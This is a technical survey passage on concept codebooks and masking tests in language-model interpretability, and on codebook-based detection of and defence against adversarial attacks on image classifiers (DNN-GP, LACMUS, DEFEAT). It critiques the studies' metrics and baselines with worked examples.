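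| Dataset | Method | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER-Movie | CLVQ-VAE | 93.2% | 35.6% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| ERASER-Movie | clustering | 28.6% | 6.0% | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Jigsaw | CLVQ-VAE | 32.8% | 18.0% | 5.9% | 30.1% |
| Jigsaw | clustering | 38.3% | 15.8% | 7.5% | 23.6% |
| AG News | CLVQ-VAE | 86.4% | 13.0% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| AG News | clustering | 46.7% | 10.5% | 4.7% | 15.0% |

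CLVQ-VAE beats clustering in eight of the twelve settings but loses in all three with Llama. The comparison also included an ordinary VQ-VAE on the lower layer alone and two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Among all these methods, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in five settings, more than any other method. The single-layer VQ-VAE came close in several of those five, with a fall of 92.8% for RoBERTa on film reviews, so linking two layers adds little there. Linking them adds much more for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, where the single-layer version caused a fall of only 1.1%.

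### When accuracy falls below chance

The 93.2% figure is suspiciously large. Film reviews have two labels, so a probe given a vector with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. Its accuracy fell from about 87% to 5.9%, so the vector still carries information about sentiment, but with the sign reversed.

Orthogonal projection can cause this. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate represents what all reviews share, the second represents sentiment, and the probe labels a review positive if the second coordinate is above zero. A positive review is at (2, 1), and its code is (1, 1). Projecting out the code leaves (0.5, −0.5), which the probe labels negative. A negative review at (2, −1) with the code (1, −1) becomes (0.5, 0.5), which the probe labels positive. Both labels flip because sentiment makes up a larger share of the code than of the review,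 so the projection subtracts more sentiment than the review contained.

The removed direction also differs from text to text, and the method picks it using the word that most influenced the prediction. The removal can therefore add information about the label. A result in an earlier version of the paper fits this explanation. For RoBERTa on film reviews, with codes linking layer 4 to layer 8, the probe scored 53% on the unaltered vectors and 74% after the removal. Garg and colleagues suggest that the removal may have cleared away noise, but the choice of direction may also have given the probe information about the label.

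The codes depend on the label. In a negative review, "entertainment" gets a code whose other words come mostly (91%) from negative reviews, and in a positive review it gets one with 97% of its words from positive reviews. Depending on the model and dataset, between 28% and 76% of content words have a different usual code when the label changes. The researchers take this as a sign that the codes capture meaning in context. It also suggests that the model's prediction is partly determined by layer 8, and that removing a code may remove the prediction rather than the evidence for it. This would help explain why 14 people who saw only a word cloud for each code guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for clustering.

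The test is therefore good evidence that the codes contain information about the prediction, but weaker evidence that the model depends on them, because the probe replaces the layers that normally process the vector.

### Vector Quantized Latent Concepts: one layer and the model's own output

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC), by the same four researchers, replaces the probe with the model's own output. The method quantises only the last layer. It assigns each encoder output deterministically to the nearest of 400 codes, and a decoder reconstructs the original activation from the code alone. Training starts from codes that lie far apart. If a code goes unused for 100 steps, the algorithm can restart it at an encoder output that the current codes fit badly. After training, the concept vector for each code is the average of all encoder outputs assigned to it.

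The experiments use the same datasets and nearly the same models as before, and compare VQLC with hierarchical clustering and with K-Means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. The test projects the concept vector out of the activation the model uses to make its prediction, then measures how much the model's confidence in that prediction changes.

| Dataset and model | VQLC | K-Means | Hierarchical clustering |
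|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| AG News, Qwen | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| ERASER-Movie, BERT | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| ERASER-Movie, Llama | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Jigsaw, Llama | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Jigsaw, Qwen | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

VQLC has the largest change in seven of the twelve settings, including five of the six with Llama and Qwen. For BERT and RoBERTa, the methods are mostly within a few hundredths of each other. In a classifier's last layer, texts with the same label probably have very similar activations, so any reasonable way of grouping them would find nearly the same direction. VQLC has a clearer advantage in memory use. With 500,000 activations, it needed 2.5 gigabytes and K-Means needed 17.5. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets.

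A comparison with sparse autoencoders shows how much the results depend on what the researchers remove. On AG News, they took each token's strongest feature in a sparse autoencoder trained on a newer Qwen model, averaged the activations of all tokens that shared that feature, and projected out the average. This changed the model's confidence by 0.338, while setting the feature itself to zero changed it by only 0.030. The average contains everything those tokens have in common, and most of that apparently has little to do with the feature. VQLC's concept vectors are also averages, so its figures probably overstate how much the model depends on what distinguishes one concept from another.

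### Keeping a few concepts and discarding the rest

To test sufficiency, the researcher has to do the opposite and keep only the chosen concepts. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) does this at eight points in the training of seven language models with between 70 million and about a billion parameters. The masks are applied to the outputs of six MLP blocks in each model, one block at a time. The concept dictionaries come from four standard matrix factorisations, including singular value decomposition, so an activation is a weighted sum of concepts, as in a sparse autoencoder, rather than a nearest code.

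The researchers use 8,000 texts to fit the dictionaries, another 4,000 to choose the masks and a further 3,000 to measure the effects. The separation matters because they select the mask that best meets the target, and a mask could do well by chance on the texts used to select it.

A mask gives each concept vector vᵢ a gate zᵢ between 0 and 1. The masked activation is

â = b + z₁u₁v₁ + z₂u₂v₂ + …

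where uᵢ is the concept's strength in this text and b is a fixed offset (zero for some factorisations). The researchers put â in place of the MLP block's original output, run the rest of the unchanged network and compare its predictions with the original ones. To choose the gates, they minimise

L(z) + 0.001 · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term penalizes each concept the mask keeps. L measures what the mask has to preserve, and the paper compares four choices. The first three are the activation itself, what a separately trained readout can extract from the activation, and the network's own predictions. In the fourth, called transfer, concepts from an earlier point in training have to reconstruct an activation of the finished model.

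A budget also limits how many concepts a dictionary can have. Its formula uses an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy, with a minimum of a quarter of the layer's width. Every estimate ended up at that minimum, so the budget is always half the width plus one, or 257 concepts in the smallest model and 1,025 in the largest. Because the budget depends only on the layer's width, a figure like "6.6% of the budget" doesn't measure how many concepts the model has.

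The table gives medians across the seven models. The shift in predictions is the KL divergence between the original and the new predictions, divided by the original prediction loss. An activation error of 1 is as bad as replacing every activation with the average.

| What the mask has to preserve | Share of budget kept | Shift in predictions | Accuracy lost (points) | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
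| Activation | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Separate readout | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| Network's predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| Transfer to the finished model | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

The third row is the surprising one. The masks discard over 90% of the budget and reconstruct the activation hardly better than its average would, but the predictions barely change. Bernas and colleagues explain how this is possible with a standard approximation. For a small error Δ in the activation,

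KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ G Δ

where the matrix G describes how strongly the predictions respond to errors in each direction. Suppose G is 10 for the first of two directions and 0.01 for the second, with no interaction between them. An error of 0.1 in the first direction costs 0.05. An error of 3 in the second costs 0.045, although its square is 900 times larger. A mask that has to preserve predictions can ignore the second direction, while one that has to preserve the activation must spend concepts on it.

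A less interesting explanation is that the network hardly needs the MLP block. The masks leave the attention heads, the other MLP blocks and the rest of the residual stream alone, so information can go around the masked block. In ModernCamemBERT, a French model, the median mask kept 0.8% of the budget, equivalent to about three concepts. The activation error was 1.000, and accuracy fell by 0.23 points. In 31% of that model's tests, no gate was above one half. If predictions survive when almost nothing is left, it makes little sense to credit the concepts that remain. The fair baseline is the damage done by replacing the block's output with its average and keeping no concepts, and a mask should be judged by how much it reduces that damage.

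However, the chosen concepts are not arbitrary. The researchers measured how strongly the loss responds to a slight change in each concept's strength. In masks with at least one gate above one half, the concepts above that threshold typically made up 7.3% of the budget and accounted for 49% of the total squared response. But taking the same number of concepts with the most energy (the largest average squared size) captured about 3 percentage points more. The search seems mostly to find large concepts, which tend to affect the loss more.

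### How sufficiency changes over training

In the three Pythia models, preserving the predictions takes more concepts as training goes on. Between the first and last checkpoints, the share of the budget that the masks keep rises by 25 to 32 percentage points, yet the shift in predictions at least doubles. One plausible reason is that the MLP blocks contribute little early in training, so almost anything can replace their output, but later layers come to depend on them more.

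The other models don't all follow this pattern. In OLMo-1B the shift also doubles, but the share of concepts kept hardly changes. In EuroBERT-210M the shift falls to about a sixth of its initial value. The cause of the difference is hard to identify because the models differ in training data, objectives and architecture, and the study covers one training run of each.

Despite the paper's title, Bernas and colleagues don't identify when in training concepts become sufficient, since they set no threshold for sufficiency. They also don't follow individual concepts from one checkpoint to the next, so a rise in the share kept could mean that the model added concepts to those it already used or replaced them with a larger set.

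### Why a concept the model needs may still be spurious

In an example from Garg and colleagues, RoBERTa labels a review negative even though it praises an actor's "decent imitation of Brando's godfather". The code for the most influential word in the review puts "imitation" in a group with "fake", "parody" and "ripped". Reviewers probably use such words more often to complain than to praise, so the code is a useful cue on average. But it is spurious, because a good imitation is a reason to like a performance.

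This code could pass both kinds of test even if the cue fails on reviews in which imitation is a compliment. If the model relies on the code, removing it would change the model's predictions and lower accuracy on typical reviews. Keeping it could be enough to reproduce many of the model's answers.

Sufficiency tests can even favour spurious concepts. The masks in the third row of the table above must reproduce the network's predictions, including the wrong ones. If a spurious cue causes some of those errors, a good mask has to keep it. Bernas and colleagues warn against treating this kind of fidelity as a guarantee of robustness.

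Telling whether a necessary concept is essential or spurious requires texts in which the usual association between concept and label doesn't hold. With film reviews, a researcher could label which ones mention imitation, then measure accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews with and without such a mention. Worst-group accuracy uses the same kind of grouping for birds and backgrounds. If the concept is spurious, removing it should raise accuracy on the groups where it misleads the model. The evaluations of CLVQ-VAE and VQLC pool all the texts in a dataset, so they can't detect this.

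### Activations the network has never met

Masking may give the next layer a vector that no real text would produce. The output can then change because the vector is strange, not because a concept is missing. As a result, a concept the network doesn't need can look necessary, and a set of concepts can fail a sufficiency test even though it contains everything the network needs. The problem is worse for claims of necessity, because a mask that preserves predictions on new texts has passed the sufficiency test despite any strangeness in the vectors.

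Garg and colleagues address it by also removing a random direction, which does little damage. This control is weak because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length, and removing it changes almost nothing. They also remove a code that belongs to another word, which is a better control. In eight of nine configurations, this does less damage than removing the right code, so removing different codebook directions is not equally harmful. But the right code probably also overlaps more with the vector, so removing it changes the vector more. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction and scale the change to the same size as the one caused by removing the right code.

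Another reply is to choose the replacement more carefully. If performance still falls with the lowest-loss constant from *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the cause cannot be a badly chosen constant. The activation may still be unfamiliar, because a constant that is harmless on average may combine oddly with the rest of a particular text. Bernas and colleagues similarly optimise the gates to give the remaining concepts a good chance of preserving the model's predictions, then check the result on texts not used in the search. They still list unfamiliar activations among the study's limitations.

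Even swapping in a familiar code from another input may create a combination that is new to the network, for example when the code contradicts information stored in other layers.

### Later layers that compensate

A mask can also do too little damage, because the rest of the network makes up for what is missing. In the simplest case, the network had stored the same information elsewhere, as the state-machine model did with its states. In other cases, later components change their output in response to the removal, which is often called self-repair.

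Some compensation comes from the way a transformer typically rescales the residual stream before each block processes it. In a simplified version, the rescaling divides the vector by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a mask sets the first coordinate to zero, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), and the next block receives the second feature 25% more strongly, although the mask did not change it. If both features support the same answer and the block adds them, the total falls from 1.4 to 1.0 instead of to 0.8, so the rescaling offsets a third of the loss without any backup component.

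Masking a concept makes it look less necessary than it was if the network compensates for the loss, and more necessary if the resulting activation is strange. Both can happen in the same experiment, so a moderate drop in accuracy might be a large direct effect partly offset by a large recovery.

VQLC avoids most of this problem by masking the last layer, which leaves little computation afterwards that could compensate. However, the test therefore shows only what the final activation contains, not which concepts earlier layers used to produce it. The sufficiency study masks one block at a time, so the rest of the network can compensate much more. The study acknowledges that redundant concepts can preserve the same behaviour, so its masks don't identify a unique set of concepts that the model uses.

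A researcher can mask the concept in every layer at once if the codebooks identify it in every layer. Alternatively, they can freeze the later components at the outputs they had before masking. This isolates the concept's direct effect, although a network with some outputs frozen is also in an unfamiliar state.

The direct effect of masking a code is more useful for finding out what the model normally relies on. For repair, the total effect matters, because the model will compensate for the mask in use just as it does in the test. If later layers can recover a spurious cue from elsewhere, masking its code in one layer will leave the predictions largely dependent on that cue.

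## DNN-GP and LACMUS: an image codebook used to detect attacks and to train classifiers

CLVQ-VAE and VQLC learn their codes from the activations of the model under study, whereas DNN-GP (Wang and colleagues, August 2024) learns its codes from images, without using the classifier. It is named after a general practitioner because Wang and colleagues want one codebook per dataset to diagnose many kinds of fault in many classifiers. DNN-GP only flags images that look wrong and does not mask anything. Three months before DNN-GP, *LACMUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposed masking concepts to train a more robust classifier. All five LACMUS authors also worked on DNN-GP.

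### A codebook learned from images

DNN-GP is a VQ-VAE with 512 codes. Wang and colleagues train one for each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (faces). The encoder turns a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors with 64 numbers each, so 64 codes represent the image. MNIST images get a 7 × 7 grid and CelebA images a 64 × 64 grid.

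Training has two rounds. The first ends in the usual codebook collapse, with many codes bunched together and unused. Wang and colleagues then run the whole training set through the encoder, group the resulting vectors into 512 clusters with k-means, and replace the old codes with the cluster centres. The second round continues training the network with the new codes.

The reset matters for detection because, if only a few codes are in use, each covers a wide range of vectors, and an attacked image tends to get the same codes as the original. The evidence that the reset works is a pair of plots of the MNIST codes, with and without the reset, rather than a count of the codes in use. The encoder also keeps changing in the second round, so some of the 512 codes may have fallen out of use again.

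### From codes to an alarm

DNN-GP summarises an image in two matrices. For each position, the index matrix records which code was assigned, and the distance matrix records the distance between the encoder's output and that code. An abnormal image might get an unusual combination of codes, or ordinary codes that are far from the encoder's output.

Both matrices have oddities. The distances are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the mass of one distribution would have to move to turn it into another. The paper does not explain how a single vector becomes a distribution. If the vector's entries are treated as unordered values, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance zero, although they could be quite different codes. The index matrix has a simpler problem, since the code numbers are arbitrary labels. Code 498 decodes to a black background, and there is no reason for code 497 to look similar.

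The method joins the two matrices, adds statistics such as the mean and variance of the distances, and compresses the result with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If this step treats the code numbers as ordinary numbers, a switch from code 3 to code 498 counts as a much larger change than a switch from 497 to 498, regardless of what the codes look like.

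A one-class support vector machine then learns the range of feature vectors that clean images produce. It sees no attacks in training, so nothing ties it to a particular kind. For a new feature vector x, it computes

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + α₂k(x₂, x) + … − ρ

k(u, v) = exp(−0.01 ‖u − v‖²)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the feature vectors of clean training images, and training sets the weights α and the threshold ρ. The similarity k is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The detector raises an alarm when f(x) is zero or less, meaning x is not similar enough to the clean images. The setting ν, here 0.04, limits the share of training images that the detector may treat as outliers.

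### Detection rates

The attacks differ mainly in how much they change the image. FGSM takes one step, moving every pixel value up or down by ε in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. PGD takes many smaller steps within the same limit. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict another class, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) also keeps its changes small. JSMA alters the most influential pixels, and the pixel attack alters at most three pixels.

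The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught. MagNet flags images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. NIC and LID use activations inside the classifier, and LID also needs attack examples for training.

| Attack | MagNet | NIC | LID | DNN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 7.0% | 43.6% | 54.0% | 100% |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 6.5% | 83.4% | 64.9% | 100% |
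| PGD, 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| CW | 23.3% | 95.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Pixel | 4.6% | – | 74.1% | 100% |
| JSMA | 5.8% | – | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 99.8% |

The test used 500 attacked images, all of which had fooled the classifier. Wang and colleagues report that the detector works well on MNIST and on CelebA, where they used 100 images, and they put the tables in an online repository. They also report 100% detection, with false positives below 5%, on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, which are versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and brightness changes.

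DNN-GP has a false positive rate of 4% in every row of the CIFAR-10 results, but the paper uses the term in two ways. It defines the rate as the share of faulty images that the detector mistakes for clean ones, which is a miss rate and would be zero wherever detection is 100%. The discussion of the results uses the ordinary meaning, the share of clean images that the detector flags as faulty, and only this meaning fits the 4%. MagNet's rate is 4% to 5%. NIC's is about 10%, apart from an entry of 94.9% for DeepFool that looks like a misprint.

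### Attacks that leave the codes almost unchanged

Wang and colleagues also compared the index matrices of clean and attacked images. For each position in the CIFAR-10 grid, they measured how often the code changed. The last column is the sum of these frequencies, which equals the average number of changed codes per image.

| Change to the image | Frequency of a code change, by position | Codes changed, out of 64 |
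|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 90–93% | 59 |
| FGSM, 32/255 | 64–72% | 43 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 60–69% | 40 |
| JSMA | 2–33% | 10 |
| Pixel | 3–29% | 8 |
| CW | 4–11% | 5 |
| DeepFool | 1–4% | 1.6 |

(The text of the paper gives a figure of over 82% for strong attacks on all datasets, which doesn't match its own heatmaps for CIFAR-10.)

DeepFool can therefore change the classifier's answer while leaving more than 62 of the 64 codes unchanged. The VQ-VAE learned to reconstruct images, so the borders between its codes depend on how images cluster. The classifier learned its own borders separately, so the two sets of borders need not coincide.

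Suppose that a single number describes each image and that the codebook has codes at 0 and 10, with the switch between them at 5. A classifier trained on the same images labels everything below 2 a cat and everything above it a dog. An attack that moves an image from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the label from cat to dog, but the code is still 0. Moving an image from 4.9 to 5.1 changes the code to 10 and leaves the label as dog.

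DNN-GP has a codebook of the data, whereas Codebook Features and the methods fitted to trained language models have codebooks of the model. If every path from input to output runs through a model's codes, two inputs with the same codes must get the same answer, so a successful attack has to change at least one code. With a codebook of the data, an attack could change the classifier's answer without changing any of the image's codes.

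A data codebook has the advantage of working with any classifier for the same kind of image, while a model codebook belongs to one network. *Vector Quantization With Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning* (2023) uses a model codebook, added to the recognition model so that features from high- and low-quality images share the same codes. In *Unveiling the Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) also look inside the network, studying how attacks affect the concepts there.

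It also matters whether the classifier receives the original input or the decoded one. *Trade-offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* studies speech recognition with codecs, which compress sound into codes and decode it. Changes in the codes under attack correlated strongly with transcription errors. Like DNN-GP's codes, a codec's codes describe the input and not the model that classifies or transcribes it. But if the recogniser receives just the decoded sound, an attack can affect the transcription only by changing the codes. In DNN-GP's detection tests, the classifier receives the attacked image directly.

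### Why 99.8% is hard to explain

If DeepFool barely changes the codes, DNN-GP's detector must use other information to detect it. The distance matrix is the obvious candidate, since an output can move away from its code without switching to another, but Wang and colleagues find that the average distances for small perturbations overlap with those for clean images.

Their statistical tests support the same conclusion. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, is 0.002 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. So for any threshold on the tested values, the shares of attacked and clean values above it differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but a gap that small can only reach significance with hundreds of thousands of values. In contrast, a threshold on the detector's own score puts 99.8% of attacked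 images on one side and 96% of clean images on the other, which would correspond to a D of at least 0.958.

These findings are consistent, because a detector that combines many features can separate groups that look identical on each feature alone. But MagNet, which also relies on an autoencoder trained on clean images, flags only 5% of DeepFool images, the same rate as for clean ones. Methods that examine the classifier's internals do far better on most of the small attacks. DNN-GP is the exception, and the paper doesn't identify which patterns in its features explain this, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

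One possible explanation lies in the detector's settings, since the false positive rate of 4% equals ν exactly. If Wang and colleagues measured the rate on the detector's training images, ν would largely guarantee that figure, and it would show little about the rate on new clean images.

The detector could flag every new image, attacked or not, because the similarity k falls very quickly with distance. In the CIFAR-10 heatmaps, the variance of the distance at a grid position is about 400 at the low end. Two clean images would then differ by an average squared distance of at least 2 × 400 × 64 = 51,200 on the distance matrix alone. At that distance, their similarity would be exp(−512), which is effectively zero. If a new image had no similarity to any training image, f(x) would equal −ρ and the detector would flag it.

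Rescaling the features first would avoid this. The paper doesn't mention rescaling, though the researchers may well have done it. Measuring the false positive rate on clean images not used to fit the detector would settle the question. Until then, the detection rates for the small attacks deserve less confidence than those for strong FGSM and PGD, which clearly change the codes.

### Decoding as a repair

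The same codebook can clean an image instead of rejecting it. If an attack leaves the codes unchanged, the decoder returns the same picture as it would for the clean image. Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST by giving the classifier the decoded images. Accuracy on attacked digits rose from zero to 95% for PGD at 32/255, 91% for DeepFool, 75% for the pixel attack and 66% for FGSM at 80/255. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 98% to 96%. Across the ten attack settings, accuracy after decoding averaged 78% and exceeded 87% in only two, although Wang and colleagues state that decoding corrects over 87% of attacked images.

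Decoding can also complete an attack. In one example, an attack weakens the tail of a 2, and the decoder turns the digit into a 0. Its codes for ordinary strokes can't represent a half-erased tail, so it must either restore the tail or remove it. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) proposes quantisation-based defences with a proven minimum accuracy under attack. DNN-GP has no such guarantee, although Wang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded.

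None of this changes what the classifier relies on. In the Waterbirds dataset, a picture of a waterbird on land shows an ordinary bird in front of an ordinary forest, so its codes are likely to be ordinary too. The detector would probably accept it, decoding would return much the same picture, and a classifier that relies on backgrounds would still label it a landbird. The drift tests can reward unnecessary alarms, because they count any alarm on a corrupted image as a success without checking whether the classifier gets that image wrong. A detector that rejects every slightly blurred photograph will score 100%, even if the classifier classifies those photographs correctly.

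### LACMUS: training on images with concepts removed

Changing what the classifier relies on requires training it, and the standard way to train against attacks is adversarial training. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the classifier's loss, y the correct label and δ a change to the image no larger than ε. At each step, the algorithm attacks the current classifier and then trains it on the result. This takes a lot of computation, mainly protects against the kind of change it trains on, and often lowers accuracy on clean images.

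LACMUS replaces the small pixel changes with missing concepts. According to a machine-written summary of the conference talk, Wang and colleagues mask latent concepts to create "conceptual adversarial examples" that work for any attack and any classifier. The method reportedly eases the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and needs less data than adversarial training. The summary includes no rule for choosing the masks, no accuracy figures and no baselines, so it is enough to describe the idea but not to judge how much robustness the method adds or how it affects accuracy on clean images.

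If the method works for any classifier, the masked codes presumably have to become images again, since an image is the one thing every image classifier accepts. With a codebook like DNN-GP's, the procedure would be to encode a training image, remove or replace some of its codes, decode what remains, and train the classifier on the result with the original label. The training loss would be the average of

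L(f(D(m · q)), y)

where q is the grid of codes, m is a mask that removes some of them and D is the decoder. The codebook still describes only the data, but this matters less than it does for detection. The classifier's weights now change in response to the masked images, so the codes affect the model through its training.

Concept masking can hide a large, visible part of a picture, so it could show the classifier a duck without its lake. Adversarial training that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels never produces such a picture.

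### Whether masking teaches essential features

A classifier trained on many images of birds without water should learn to recognise them by the bird. But masking concepts at random will also sometimes remove the bird and leave only the lake. The image is still labelled "waterbird", so the classifier can lower its loss on that image only by relying on the lake.

A small calculation shows how these effects balance. Let e be the bird's appearance and s the background, each +1 if it points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird". Masking sets either one to 0. Suppose both bird types are equally common, the appearance the network can make out is right 90% of the time, the background is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent for a given label. The best possible score, in log-odds, is then

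e · ln(0.90 / 0.10) + s · ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.20e + 2.94s

A waterbird on land has e = 1 and s = −1. Its score is −0.74, and the classifier calls it a landbird.

If each feature is masked at random, the best score is 2.20e when the background is missing and 2.94s when the bird is missing. The weights are the same in every case, so the classifier that was best without masking is still the best with it. Masking only the background would change which classifier is best, because s would then never help in training, but someone has to know that the background is the spurious part.

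Random masking can still help a network that hasn't reached the best weights. A network may learn about water quickly and then learn little about birds, because the loss is already small. Training on images with the water masked would force it to learn more about birds. If the bird's appearance is 99% reliable once the network has learned it properly, its weight becomes ln 99, or 4.60, and the waterbird on land gets a score of 1.66, which is correct. So the outcome depends on whether the essential features predict the training labels better than the spurious ones do, and masking can't supply that information if the training data lack it.

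Masking individual grid positions tends to remove small details of the animal and almost never removes the whole background. Suppose that the water fills 30 of 64 positions, the beak fills one, and each position is masked with a probability of one half. The beak disappears from half of the images, but all of the water disappears from only about one in a billion. Masking a code everywhere it appears removes the background far more often. If three codes represent water and each is masked with a probability of one half, all of the water disappears from one image in eight.

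Even then, neighbouring codes may still contain some information about the concept. In the pixel attack on DNN-GP, changing at most three pixels altered eight codes on average, although three pixels can lie in at most three of the 4 × 4 blocks that correspond to grid positions. The encoder evidently combines information from overlapping regions, so the code for a patch of grass beside a lake may also contain information about the lake.

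The word "adversarial" suggests that the masks are chosen to raise the loss. Such masks would target whatever the classifier currently uses most. Like any rule that masks the most influential concept, this helps only until the classifier learns to rely on the bird.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper on vision transformers, avoids this by deciding in advance which concepts define a class, such as a long beak and wings for a bird. It automatically locates those concepts in each image, then trains the model so that the regions that most affect its answer match the located ones. The knowledge of what is essential comes from outside the classifier and its training labels, and a codebook learned only by reconstructing images does not contain it.

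### What a test of the claim would need

We can't tell from accuracy under attack whether a classifier relies on essential features. Small perturbations can't turn a lake into a forest, so a classifier that relies entirely on lakes in the background could resist them well. Accuracy under noise or blur has the same problem, because both leave the background in place. Worst-group accuracy on a dataset like Waterbirds would be a better test.

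The choice of baseline is just as important. *RANDOM MASK* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020) builds random masks into a convolutional network, without a codebook or concepts. It reports state-of-the-art results, without adversarial training, against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the network. The adversarial examples that do fool the network often fool people too, which suggests that it relies on some of the same features as people do, though this doesn't test whether it relies on backgrounds. If LACMUS showed similar resistance to attacks, it would be hard to credit the concepts rather than the masking.

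A comparison with random masks of the same total size, applied directly to the image, would show what the codebook adds. A classifier trained on unmasked decoded images would be another useful baseline, because some of the robustness could come from the decoder. Decoding removes fine detail, and on MNIST that was enough to undo most of the attacks. The decoder also learned only from complete grids of codes, so it may fill a gap with a smear that no photograph contains, and a classifier trained on such images might mostly learn to handle smears.

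## Discrete codes and suppressed concepts as defences at prediction time

LACMUS masks concepts during training, while three other defences use codes or concepts at prediction time. *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes DEFEAT, which rounds an image's features to codes so that small changes to the pixels have less effect. *Concept-Based Masking* blurs the parts of an image that activate the most influential concepts, which is intended to blur any adversarial patch. *SSCD* (Nguyen, Thaker and colleagues) describes the Sparse Semantic Concept Defense, which classifies an image using only concepts relevant to the task, so added snow, for example, should not affect the prediction.

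### What rounding does to a small change

Suppose a latent representation is a single number, and the codebook has one code at −1 for landbirds and another at +1 for waterbirds. The quantiser replaces each latent value with the nearest code, so the boundary between them is at 0. A picture of a waterbird has the latent value 0.8, and an attack lowers it to 0.5. The nearest code is still +1, so the classifier receives the same input as before and its prediction does not change.

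A less typical waterbird has the latent value 0.1. The same attack lowers it to −0.2, which changes the nearest code from 1 to −1. Quantisation makes the attack stronger for this picture, because the classifier's input changes by 2 instead of the 0.3 it would change by without a codebook.

These effects can cancel out over many images. If the latent values are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the attack moves each of them 0.3 towards the boundary, 15% of the images change code. The quantised value of each of those images changes by 2, so the average change over all images is 0.3, the same as without a codebook. Quantisation helps only if few images lie near a boundary. The commitment loss of a VQ-VAE helps with this by pulling latent vectors towards their codes. If every value were within 0.5 of a code, a shift of 0.3 would never change which code it is assigned.

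However, attackers change pixels, and the encoder determines how far the latent value moves. If a barely visible change can move the value by 3, even the waterbird at 0.8 ends up with the wrong code. Real images also have many codes. If an attack had a 10% chance of changing each of 49 codes independently, fewer than one image in a hundred would keep them all. The classifier might still make the same prediction, depending on how it uses the changed codes.

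### DEFEAT: rounding the features of CLIP

DEFEAT protects CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and short texts into vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by finding the text, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector is closest to the image's. Adversarial training of the whole model takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues freeze CLIP's image and text encoders and train a few small additions. Paper Notes' *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, a third-party summary, describes the details and results.

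CLIP's image encoder produces one vector for each patch of the picture and one for the whole picture. DEFEAT passes the patch vectors through a VQ-VAE, then combines the decoded patches into a single vector using a learned weighted sum. If it quantised the whole-picture vector instead, the method would be simpler, but the prediction would depend on one code, and a wrong code would probably mean a wrong class.

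Rounding also discards useful information. DEFEAT therefore makes a second prediction from the original whole-picture vector, which it doesn't quantise, and averages the two:

p = (p_codes + p_original) / 2

In the text prompt, learned vectors replace the words "a photo of a", and a penalty keeps the text features close to those of the handwritten prompt. DEFEAT trains only on attacked images, which PGD generates again in every pass through the data.

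The table shows results averaged over 11 datasets, with 16 training images per class and attacks limited to ε = 4/255. APT and FAP are earlier defences that also learn prompts for a frozen CLIP model.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.67% | 10.79% |
| APT | 51.08% | 20.26% |
| FAP | 50.50% | 19.82% |
| DEFEAT | 50.98% | 36.05% |

DEFEAT matches APT on clean images and beats it by almost 16 points under attack. The lead is smaller on harder tests. With 16 training images per class on ImageNet, DEFEAT's accuracy under attack is 19.06% and APT's is 12.02%. On related datasets that the same models did not train on, the figures are 10.96% and 7.65%.

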